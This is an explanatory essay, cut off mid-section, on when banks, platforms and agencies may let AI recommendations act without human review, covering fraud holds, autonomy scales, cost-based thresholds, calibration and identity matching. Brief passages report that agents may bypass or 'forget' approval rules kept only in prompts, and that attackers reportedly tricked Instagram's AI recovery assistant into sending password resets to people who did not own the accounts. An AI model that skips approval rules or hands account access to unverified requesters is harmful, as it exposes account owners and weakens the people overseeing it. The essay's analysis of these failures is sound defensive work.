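# When institutions may let an AI recommendation act automatically

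## How a recommendation becomes an action

Banks, public agencies, insurers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more cases than their staff could read. The software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, a claim to be false or an applicant to be a poor risk, and then recommends a response. The recommendation becomes an automatic action when it takes effect on a person or an account without anyone having decided that particular case. How often an institution can safely allow this depends on how accurate the software is, how reliably the institution knows whom it is dealing with, how well it has checked the facts, and how quickly and fully it can correct a mistake.

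### One payment, from data to appeal

Suppose a customer of a British bank orders a transfer of £4,800 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's computers start with the amount, her usual spending, the phone she is using, and whatever other banks have shared about the receiving account. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, also describes live signals that mobile networks pass to banks, and software that detects unusual behaviour even from someone with the right password. A model turns the data into a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely the payment resembles past frauds. A rule then recommends holding any payment that scores above 0.90. A hold is a short, expiring delay of one transaction, much milder than a freeze, which suspends a person's access to an account or benefit until someone lifts it.

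Nothing happens to the customer until the hold is authorised. An analyst may review the payment and agree to the hold, or the bank may have set its systems to authorise every hold with a score above 0.90. British rules allow payment firms to delay a payment by up to four business days to investigate it if there are reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A payment ordered on a Friday can therefore be delayed until the following Thursday.

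Execution occurs when the payment system stops the transfer. The next step is notice, in which the bank must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment and why, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. The last step is appeal, in which the customer rings the bank and explains, for example, that the money is the deposit on a flat. Someone with the power to release the payment may or may not review the case.

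A person can be involved at any step in this chain. Engineers chose the data, and a risk committee chose the 0.90 threshold, probably months earlier. An auditor may read a sample of the week's holds, and a complaints handler may hear the customer's appeal. But only the analyst at the authorisation step sees this customer's payment before the bank decides whether to hold it.

### Taking the authorisation step away

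Once the bank removes the analyst, the committee that set the threshold at 0.90 has in effect decided thousands of payments in advance without seeing any of them. The first person to think about this payment will be whoever answers the phone when the customer complains, and if she doesn't complain, perhaps nobody will. The bank also loses the running check on its scores that an analyst provides by occasionally overruling the software.

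*When the Machine Starts to Act*, a 2026 essay by a computer scientist, describes this loss as the removal of the human interval between knowing and doing, in which someone might notice that a possible action is wrong or premature. The essay proposes four tests for when an output has stopped being advice: whether the system can change something outside itself, whether it chooses the means, whether the consequences would be hard to undo, and whether the action matters for people, rights or institutions. The test about choosing the means suits AI agents, which can plan steps and use tools to change other systems, but it fits the bank's hold badly. A rule that stops every payment scored above 0.90 chooses nothing, yet the customer's money still doesn't move. What matters to her is whether a person decided her case, so an old-fashioned rule engine can produce automatic actions just as an agent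 can.

### The terms, applied to the payment

Autonomy is how far a system may decide and act before a person must approve. The bank could let the software hold single payments of up to £10,000, for no more than 24 hours and no more than 200 times an hour, but take no other action on an account. Bounded autonomy is permission with such limits on the type of action, amount, volume and duration. The volume limit matters most when something breaks. If a faulty update pushes every score above 0.90, the software stops 200 customers' payments in the first hour instead of 20,000.

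Identity assurance is the strength of the evidence that a person, an account or a software agent is who or what the bank takes it to be. The transfer involves three identities that could be false. The person holding the phone may be a thief. The receiving account may not belong to the letting agent named on the invoice. The instruction to hold the payment should come from the bank's own fraud system, but another program could send it using that system's credentials.

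Verification means checking, with evidence other than the system's own output, that the facts behind a recommendation are true. Running the model again and getting 0.93 again does not verify them, but calling the customer or asking the receiving bank might. EMM Legal notes that the regulations allow the delay so that the bank can contact the payer, the police or other banks. Confirming the customer's identity is not enough, because in authorised push payment fraud, which the regulations are meant to reduce, a criminal deceives the real account holder into making the payment herself.

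Recourse is how the customer learns of the hold, contests it, gets it lifted and receives compensation. Reversibility is how fully and how soon the bank can return her to the position she would have been in without the hold. She loses little if the bank releases the money within the hour, but if it releases the money on Thursday, after the flat has gone to someone else, lifting the hold does not repair the harm.

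Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that reversibility is a property of the action and doesn't depend on who authorises it. A payment hold, for example, is no easier to undo because an analyst signed it off. They measure reversibility by the practical effort of rolling back a change. In the payment system, that might take only a few keystrokes, so a bank that wants to measure reversibility as the customer experiences it also has to count losses such as a flat the customer lost because of the hold.

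### What a system can do and what it may decide alone

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines an agent's action-space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. A fraud system that can only read payment records has a different action-space from one that can freeze any account in the bank. The framework treats autonomy separately, as depending on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

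An AI agent's capability and its autonomy can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background, unsupervised. This agent has little capability but high autonomy. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user before using them. In a bank, the first kind might be a program that scans every payment overnight and writes a report. The second might be a program that can freeze any account, but only when a member of staff tells it to. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. An institution can still require a very capable system to ask before each step, and better performance on a test does not by itself oblige the institution to drop that requirement.

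A bank can instruct an agent not to freeze accounts, or it can withhold the permission to freeze them. IMDA prefers withholding permission, because access controls prevent the agent from calling the tool. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA also recommends that the surrounding system enforce human approval where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt.

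Safin and Balta doubt that an organisation in a regulated field can set an agent's autonomy and action-space independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to catch errors, so the agent can work reliably only if its action-space shrinks to what it can handle unaided. They rank action-space, which they call agency, in five steps, from reasoning over supplied text, through reading outside sources and writing drafts that a caseworker can amend, up to making payments and final entries in official records. Their argument is persuasive as engineering sense, but their trade-off curves are sketches that are not based on measurements.

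Two closely related scales describe autonomy itself. Feng and colleagues set out five roles a user can take, and IMDA, which cites their essay, sets out four levels of human involvement. The scales line up roughly as follows.

| User's role (five-role scale) | What the user does | Nearest level (four-level scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Agent proposes, human operates |
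| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate |
| Consultant | Gives guidance and preferences while the agent leads | No exact match; closest to collaboration |
| Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Agent operates, human approves |
| Observer | Watches the agent's activity | Agent operates, human observes |

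The middle levels of the Singapore scale differ in how much human approval the agent needs, for example to make payments. When agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval before making any payment, but when the agent operates and the human approves, it may need approval only for payments above a set amount.

An example at the low end is a system that IMDA describes at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private-banking arm. Its agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each performs a narrow task such as extraction or checking. Designated staff validate and approve the result. The system does not decide on credit, risk or whether to accept the client. An example at the high end would be fraud software that holds the £4,800 transfer without human approval,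 leaving an analyst to read the log the next morning.

What that analyst could do about it depends on which scale the bank uses. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an observer's only control is an emergency switch that stops the whole agent, so the analyst could shut down fraud screening but could not use the agent's controls to release one woman's deposit. Safin and Balta let the observer intervene, and IMDA mentions audits after the fact. A bank that reports having "a human observing" therefore tells readers very little about whether anyone can correct a single case.

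A disengaged approver may approve actions without reading them, in which case the authorisation step remains but no longer involves judgement. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open question.

Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of involving a person. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. Adding a checkpoint moves that step towards the approver's end of the scale, and removing it moves the step towards the observer's. The other way is a pause that the agent starts, for instance because its confidence has fallen below a threshold or its inputs contradict one another. This saves staff time by letting routine cases run without interruption but, unlike a checkpoint, it works only if the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

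### Freezing, denying and escalating

A hold touches one payment. Institutions also use AI to recommend actions that reach further into a person's affairs, and three of them raise most of the difficulties. Freezing an account or a benefit cuts a person off from money already in place, including money for rent and food. Denying a product means refusing someone a loan, an insurance policy or an account that they have applied for. Escalating a case means passing it to an investigator, a senior decision-maker or an outside authority. (Safin and Balta use "escalation" more narrowly, for the pause that an agent starts.)

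In the example, the bank could freeze the customer's account because it suspects a thief is using it, reject her later overdraft application because of the flag on her record, or refer her to its financial crime team. The referral may have no effect she can see, at least at first. The same score of 0.93 can lead to any of these actions, and the bank may require a person to authorise one but not the others.

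### Why institutions automate, and why they hesitate

Speed and volume are the clearest reasons to automate. UK Finance counted 4.06 million confirmed cases of payment fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before, with losses of £1.28 billion. That is about eight cases a minute. UK Finance describes this as eight people defrauded every minute, but it counts each card or account as a case, so one person with two stolen cards counts twice. No team of analysts could review every payment in time. Banks also stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way. That figure does not account for the genuine payments that the same controls delayed or refused.

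Banks also have a financial motive. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, and UK Finance reports that victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the reimbursement scheme in its first year. A bank that lets the £4,800 go to a criminal may well have to reimburse the customer. Consistency is another motive. Bank of Singapore built its memo-drafting system partly to make the analysis more uniform and complete, since two members of staff may read the same documents differently.

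The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 57% had AI for fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond, and 73% expected greater efficiency from AI by 2030. But 70% named unreliable outputs among the main risks, and 55% named the loss of human oversight. Firms and regulators also disagreed about who is responsible for a mistake. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution (38%), but only 18% of firms did the same. Firms most often said responsibility should be decided case by case.

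Speed is the chief argument for automation, but it is also a reason for caution. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that people asked to watch continuously get tired and trust the machine too much. A wrong hold harms the customer, while a missed fraud does a different harm to the customer or the bank. Both also take staff time, which costs money.

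British financial firms use AI agents widely but give them little autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. About 80% had deployed them. The most common use was decision support, at 80%, while 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

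Much of the bounded autonomy suggested by the 46% may have little to do with customers, because the most widespread agents were for coding and office productivity. No more than 9% of the firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The survey questions concerned agents, so these percentages do not show how many firms let older fraud-scoring software stop a payment without human approval.

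## The cost of acting, waiting and asking a person

A bank that lets software act alone has to choose a cut-off, such as a score of 0.90 above which the software holds a payment. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides a better way to choose it than picking a number that keeps customer calls manageable. The bank estimates how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and lets the software act only when the expected harm from acting is lower than from not acting.

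### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the suspected problem is real, W the cost of a wrongful action, and M the loss from failing to act on a real problem. If the bank acts, it makes a mistake only when the customer is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the problem is real, so the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

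p > W / (W + M)

When a wrongful action and a missed problem cost the same, the threshold for acting is 50%. When a missed problem costs nine times as much, the threshold drops to 10%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If a bank records a stolen sum as a loss when it misses a fraud and as a gain when it stops one, it counts the same money twice and sets its threshold too low.

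### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the bank builds a detector for accounts that thieves have taken over, and considers freezing every account it flags. The figures here are invented. Thieves have taken over 1% of the accounts the detector checks (the base rate). It catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 288 flagged cases, 90 are fraudulent, so the precision is 31%. It is this low because honest cases are so common that even 2% of them outnumber all the fraudulent ones.

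The detector's overall accuracy doesn't show this. It is right in 97.9% of cases, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right in 99%. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) found the same problem in a more sophisticated method, which gives each case a set of possible labels guaranteed to include the true one at least 90% of the time. On data about heavy trucks, where 1.7% of cases were failures, some models met the 90% target overall, but their sets included the true label for fewer than 1% of the failures.

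Precision also depends on the base rate. If fraud fell to 0.2% of cases, the same detector's precision would be 8%, and if fraud rose to 5%, it would be 70%. So if a bank takes a detector that works well on newly opened accounts and uses it on customers of 20 years, most of the people it flags may be honest. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability that was correct at one base rate so that it is correct at another. The formula assumes that only the share of fraud has changed, and that fraudulent and honest cases each look the same as before.

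### One detector, two thresholds

Freezing an account that a thief controls saves £2,000, so M is £2,000. A wrongful freeze costs the customer £60 a day in missed bills, borrowing and wasted time. If the bank releases honest customers within one day, W is £60 and the threshold is 60/2,060, or 2.9%. If release takes 30 days and the freeze causes a further £1,500 of lasting damage, such as a lost tenancy, W is £3,300 and the threshold is 3,300/5,300, or 62%.

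The detector's 31% precision easily passes the first test but fails the second. The bank could pass the second by improving the software enough to cut wrongful flags from 2% of honest cases to about 0.55%, or by releasing people sooner. At 31% precision, freezing costs less than doing nothing if W is below about £909, which is about 15 days at £60 a day if there is no lasting damage.

A threshold therefore goes out of date when the institution around the software changes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold an economic quantity rather than an engineering constant, and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can update the threshold. For example, if a backlog of appeals means that unfreezing an account takes 30 days instead of one, a bank that keeps its old threshold will go on freezing accounts as if the delay were still one day.

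### Asking a person

The bank can also refer the case to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when a machine should leave a case unclassified, which is when the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold. The more cases the machine leaves unclassified, the fewer errors it makes on the rest.

Suppose a reviewer always gets the answer right and costs £25 per case. The account stays open while the reviewer works, so half of any fraud loss still occurs. The expected costs per flagged case are as follows.

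| Choice | Cost if the customer is honest (69%) | Cost if the fraud is real (31%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, release in one day | £60 | £0 | £41 |
| Freeze, release in 30 days with lasting damage | £3,300 | £0 | £2,269 |
| Review with the account open | £25 | £1,025 | £338 |
| Do nothing | £0 | £2,000 | £625 |

With fast release, freezing is by far the cheapest option. Review would cost more even if the reviewer's time were free, because the thief keeps spending while the reviewer reads. With slow release, review is best, and freezing costs the bank more than ignoring its detector would. When review is available, the bank also has to release people sooner for a freeze to be the better choice. A freeze that does no lasting damage is better than doing nothing if it ends within 15 days, but better than a £25 review only if it ends within eight.

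These averages treat all 288 flagged cases alike. If the detector gives each case its own probability, the bank can use two cut-offs, leaving cases with low probabilities alone, acting on those with high probabilities and reviewing the rest. With slow release, the bank should review cases between 2.5% and 76% and freeze only those above 76%. With fast release, it should review only cases between 2.5% and 3.3%, and it can automatically freeze almost everything above that.

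Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse this arrangement for an organisation that can review only a fixed number of cases. They show that it should review the cases closest to 50% when all mistakes are equally harmful. This rule works poorly for freezes, because one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Under slow release, a case at 10% is worth reviewing even though the software rates the customer as very likely honest.

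Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and the table is based on the same assumption. Singh and colleagues instead add the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. In the slow-release example, using a reviewer who gets one in nine flagged cases wrong is no better than doing nothing, because each honest customer the reviewer wrongly freezes loses £3,300.

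Singh and colleagues also tested referral on 15 public datasets, including credit defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. They assumed that a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. When a review cost half as much as a false alarm, referring the ambiguous cases cut the average cost by 39% compared with a single cost-based threshold. Referral remained cheaper as long as reviewers erred in fewer than 18% of cases. The two limits differ because the more costly mistake was missing a problem in these tests but is acting in a slow freeze.

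### Waiting for information

For the slow freeze, the simple formula gave a threshold of 62%, but when review is available, the bank should freeze only above 76%. The formula compares freezing now with never freezing, and leaves out the option of learning more and freezing later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of being able to learn more before deciding on irreversible land development. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land now or in a second period. The future benefits of developing it and of preserving it are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. An owner who waits can use that information to choose between building and preserving, but one who builds now can't undo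 it if preservation turns out to be better.

A and B are the uncertain future values of the two choices, and E stands for the expected value. E[max(A, B)], the value of choosing after the news arrives, is at least as large as max(E[A], E[B]), the value of choosing now on the best available guess. The difference is the option value, which doesn't depend on the owner being afraid of risk.

Under slow release, when a case has a 70% chance of fraud, freezing at once has an expected cost of £990 and doing nothing has an expected cost of £1,400, so under the simple rule the bank should freeze. Reviewing first has an expected cost of only £725, because it spares the honest customers, who make up 30% of such cases, a harm that the bank could not undo. The bank should therefore wait for the review, even though the probability of fraud is above 62%.

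Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, names three conditions for the extra weight: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. A frozen account that sits in a queue for three weeks before anyone opens the file meets only the first two, because the bank learns nothing while the customer pays £60 a day.

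The land model has only one irreversible choice, but in fraud both mistakes may be permanent, because stolen money can be as hard to recover as a lost tenancy. This is the best argument for short holds. Suppose the bank blocks payments from a flagged account for one day while the reviewer works, at the same £60 cost to an honest customer. The expected cost is £66, with £25 for the review and £41 for the harm to honest customers. That is about a fifth of the cost of reviewing with the account open. It is also more complete than the £41 figure for the fast-release freeze, which leaves out what the bank must spend to find and release honest customers within a day.

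### How judges handle the same choice

Courts face this problem whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side before the trial has established who is right. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf analysed the standard for such orders in a 1978 article, and a judge later turned the analysis into algebra. According to Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a court should grant the injunction only if:

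P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. Rearranging the formula shows that the court should grant the order when P exceeds Hd / (Hd + Hp). This is the same as the threshold for a freeze, written with different letters.

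The court's version counts only irreparable harm. In that case, a maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, leaving it with between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. Normally the distributor could have waited and claimed damages. Posner found the harm irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and would probably never pay. Harm to third parties also counts, and a court can add it to either side. For a frozen account, that would include harm to an unpaid landlord and to children who live on the money.

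A plaintiff who obtains an injunction must also post a bond, $5 million in this case, from which the defendant can recover losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the court should leave losses the bond would cover out of its calculation. A bank can't apply this rule directly because it both requests the freeze and decides whether to grant it. Compensating the customer would only move part of W from the customer to the bank.

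Bray's advice on timing applies better here. Judges who have publicly predicted the result of a case tend to stick to the prediction, so Bray wants more injunctions to expire, with agreed milestones at which the court reconsiders them. Similarly, a bank has to justify renewing a hold that expires, whereas an open-ended freeze leaves the customer to argue for ending it.

Posner presented the formula as an aid to analysis and conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on its factors. A concurring judge in the Seventh Circuit case *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* found it "intellectually diverting" but preferred the traditional standards. Bray quotes the legal scholar Douglas Laycock, who objects that harms and probabilities are ranges of possible developments, which no single number can represent even in theory.

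Laycock is right about the ranges, but a bank can put ranges through the formula. If the lasting damage from a slow freeze is between £500 and £5,000, the threshold lies between 53% and 77%, and a detector with 31% precision is below it throughout. If a day's freeze costs between £20 and £300, the threshold lies between 1% and 13%, and the detector is above it throughout. The bank can decide both cases with rough figures. Where precision falls inside the threshold's range, the bank has good reason to ask a person.

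### Whether the score is a probability

The formula requires a probability, and a fraud score may not be one. A score of 0.93 is calibrated if about 93% of the payments that receive it are fraudulent. If only half are, then under slow release, freezing those accounts would cost £1,650 each on average and leaving them alone £1,000, yet the software would freeze every one. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, overconfidence in effect lowers the threshold, so the system acts too often.

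Language models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death, the models put their chance of being within a year at 34%, but it was about 10%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. An institution therefore can't correct the problem by subtracting nine points from every score, and stated confidence is most misleading in difficult cases, where the institution most needs a warning.

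A model may also answer when its stated confidence is too low to justify answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models answered almost everything, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide. When the researchers applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam, though every score stayed below zero. A bank therefore has reason to compute the threshold in ordinary code outside the model, rather than write the costs into a prompt and rely on the model to weigh them.

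Banks can check calibration by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were real. Some software ranks cases correctly but exaggerates their probabilities. For one family of such classifiers, Elkan recommends finding the right cut-off from data. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports that confidence scores can improve by the usual statistical measures without leading to better decisions, so a bank should also compare what its freezes cost before and after any correction.

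### Who pays, and how fraudsters respond

Even with well-calibrated probabilities, an institution can apply the formula correctly to the wrong costs. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%. The calculation leaves out the consequences for a customer who couldn't pay.

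The same omission would lead to wrong decisions in the freeze example. If a wrongful freeze costs the bank £20 in staff time however long it lasts, the bank's own threshold is 1%, while the threshold that counts everyone's losses under slow release is 62%. To save money, the bank would freeze all 288 accounts, and honest customers would lose about £650,000. The duty to reimburse fraud victims gives British banks even more reason to freeze accounts, because they then bear much of M themselves.

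This objection is to the bank's incentives, and the formula shows the size of the gap. A regulator can close part of it by making the bank compensate customers whose money it wrongly freezes, as the injunction bond does for defendants. Compensation is imperfect because the injured party still has to prove the loss, as Posner noted of the bond. A customer may find it hard to prove that a landlord chose another tenant because a deposit was late. A bank's board can also require staff to count the customer's losses as well as the bank's when they set thresholds.

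Fraudsters change their behaviour once they learn what triggers a freeze. Elkan's correction for a new base rate doesn't help, because it assumes that frauds look the way they always did. If fraudsters learn to evade the detector so that it catches 45% of frauds instead of 90%, precision falls from 31% to 19%. The fast-release freeze is still worth making, since 19% is far above its 2.9% threshold, but a freeze that had only just cleared its threshold would do more harm than good. A bank has to keep measuring precision on recent cases, and it should leave a wide margin over the threshold wherever it can't measure often.

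### A hearing whatever it costs

Some people reject comparing expected costs because they think an institution owes a person a hearing before it takes away access to money, no matter how much other people would save without one. They have a point, because the formula adds up gains and losses across everyone and so can justify ruining one honest customer if the bank stops enough fraud elsewhere. American constitutional law is less absolute, since the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs the risk of error against the burden of more procedure.

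Someone who holds the strict view can still use the arithmetic by treating the hearing as a limit on the available choices. If the bank may not freeze an account until it has heard the customer, both freezes are ruled out, leaving review at £338 and doing nothing at £625. Under fast release, the rule costs about £296 per flagged case, the difference between review and the one-day freeze. Under slow release it costs nothing, because review was already the cheapest choice. A less strict rule, which allows a one-day hold if the hearing takes place during it, reduces the cost to £66 per case. A bank that can hear customers within a day therefore avoids most of the conflict between the right to a hearing and the cheapest choice.

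## Identity of the person affected, the person asking and the system acting

The cost calculations above assume that a freeze falls on the person the evidence concerns. An institution can get this wrong even when the evidence is sound. It may attach a record to a customer who only shares a name with the person in it, or act on a request from someone who has no right to make it. After something has gone wrong, it may also be unable to tell which of its programs acted or who authorized it. These mistakes need different checks. For example, a bank that has correctly confirmed a caller's identity may still confuse her with someone on a sanctions list.

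### Matching customers to a list

Suppose a bank screens one million customers against a list of 10,000 names. The software compares every customer with every name, which makes 10 billion pairs. If it wrongly matches one pair in every 100 million, it produces about 100 false matches. If ten customers really are on the list and the software finds all of them, 10 of the 110 alerts are correct, a precision of about 9%. Precision is lower if it misses any of the ten.

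The error rate of one in 100 million applies to each pair, and each customer is part of 10,000 pairs. An innocent customer therefore has about a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, while only one customer in 100,000 is on the list. If the list doubles to 20,000 names and none of the new names belongs to a customer, the bank gets 200 false matches and precision falls below 5%.

A second identifier can greatly reduce false matches. If one false match in 50 also shares a year of birth, requiring the years to agree cuts the false matches from 100 to two and raises precision to 83%. The gain is smaller when the list is incomplete. If half its entries have no birth year and the bank keeps those matches to avoid missing anyone, about 51 false matches remain and precision rises only to 16%.

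These errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone whose name resembles a listed name will match at every bank that uses the same software and list. A second bank's alert therefore does not confirm the first, because both come from the same comparison.

### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, sold lenders a product that did this kind of matching badly. From 2002, it added an alert to a person's credit report if their name matched one on a US Treasury list of people barred from doing business in the country on national security grounds. The software compared only first and last names. At first it also accepted similar names, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes", according to the federal appeals court's opinion in the resulting lawsuit, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020).

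In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car with his wife, and the salesman told him that he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report named two listed men, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The same report gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976. The dates were evidence that he was neither man, but the software had not compared them and the salesman refused to look into it. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

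TransUnion matched Treasury alerts to people by name alone, although it checked at least one other identifier, such as an address or date of birth, before adding a tax lien or bankruptcy to someone's file. The alerts were the only information it handled this way, and they were also its most damaging label. In 2010 another appeals court had upheld a verdict against TransUnion over a similar alert and pointed out that the company could have compared birth dates. TransUnion responded by requiring exact name matches, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If those figures are shares of the people screened, 0.5% still means 5,000 false alerts for every million people. TransUnion could not show that any alert had been correct.

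The company also changed its wording from "match" to "potential match" in November 2010, although the report the dealer saw three months later still listed the name as a match. More cautious wording might not have helped Ramirez. TransUnion told him in a letter that a financial institution must check whether a customer who is a possible match is the listed person. The alert was in effect a recommendation to check, but the dealer treated it as a reason to refuse. A person made that decision, so the refusal was not automatic, but he added no information that the software lacked.

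Ramirez then had trouble finding out what the file contained. TransUnion repeatedly told him by telephone that his report had no alert, and sent him a copy that omitted it. In a separate letter, TransUnion told him that his name was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. The company removed the alert after he wrote to it on a lawyer's advice.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters between January and July 2011. Everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their own report, so the figure leaves out people TransUnion labelled who never asked. In those seven months TransUnion sent potential lenders the reports of 1,853 class members, but sent none for the other 6,332. A jury awarded the class about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

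The Supreme Court overturned that award in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* on 25 June 2021. It held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could sue in federal court over the false labels (Los Angeles Times, 2021, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists*). Only Ramirez could sue on the two claims about the letters, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a letter calling someone a potential terrorist is harmful in itself, and that Congress had given these people a right to sue.

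Under the ruling, people who are falsely matched may have no claim in federal court until someone acts on the match, even though the error is easiest to correct before then. An institution that bases its matching standard on its legal exposure will therefore check too little.

### An assistant that could hand over an account

On Meta's Instagram, the weak point in 2026 was the identity of the person asking. People locked out of their accounts could use an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support, which would email them a password reset link. Whoever receives such a link can set a new password and shut out the previous user, so the authority to send it was close to the authority to give the account away.

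According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the email address a requester supplied was the one already on the account. People received links for accounts they did not own and could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

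Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The total is probably an upper bound. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta describes its count of 37 users there as an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets.

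The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, which intruders briefly covered with pro-Iranian messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). Instructions for the attack had begun to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the problem. If the 20,225 resets were spread evenly over 44 days, there were about 460 a day, which could easily go unnoticed among genuine requests on a platform of that size. A limit on volume is useful against a sudden fault, but it would probably not have caught these resets.

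Accounts of the cause differ. Meta says the tool worked as intended and the bug was in separate code. The people who spread the instructions described the attack as tricking a chatbot, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared it to criminals persuading human support staff to grant access. The remedy is much the same either way. Ordinary code should compare the two email addresses before the system sends any link, because a requester cannot talk that code into skipping the comparison. Meta said it would fix that check before relaunching the tool.

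Meta had reason to automate account recovery. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security said that recovering a locked account, especially a valuable one, could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. In a letter published by NAAG (2024), the association of US state attorneys general, officials complained that account takeovers were unusually frequent and persistent on Meta's platforms. They quoted the owner of a blocked business account who had tried every way to reach the company and got no answer. An assistant that could restore access in minutes would have helped such people greatly if it had restored access to the rightful owners.

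Meta disabled the tool on the day of discovery, cancelled the outstanding links and required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account. Those steps returned control of the accounts but could not undo any exposure of private information. The intruders had access to direct messages, birth dates and contact details, and Meta does not know what they read. An IT department may reasonably treat password resets as low-risk, but only because it already knows its staff.

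### How much proof to ask for

Meta's system skipped a simple check, but institutions often have to decide how demanding a check should be. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) base the strictness of a check on the harm an impostor could do. They are written for federal agencies, but companies may also adopt them.

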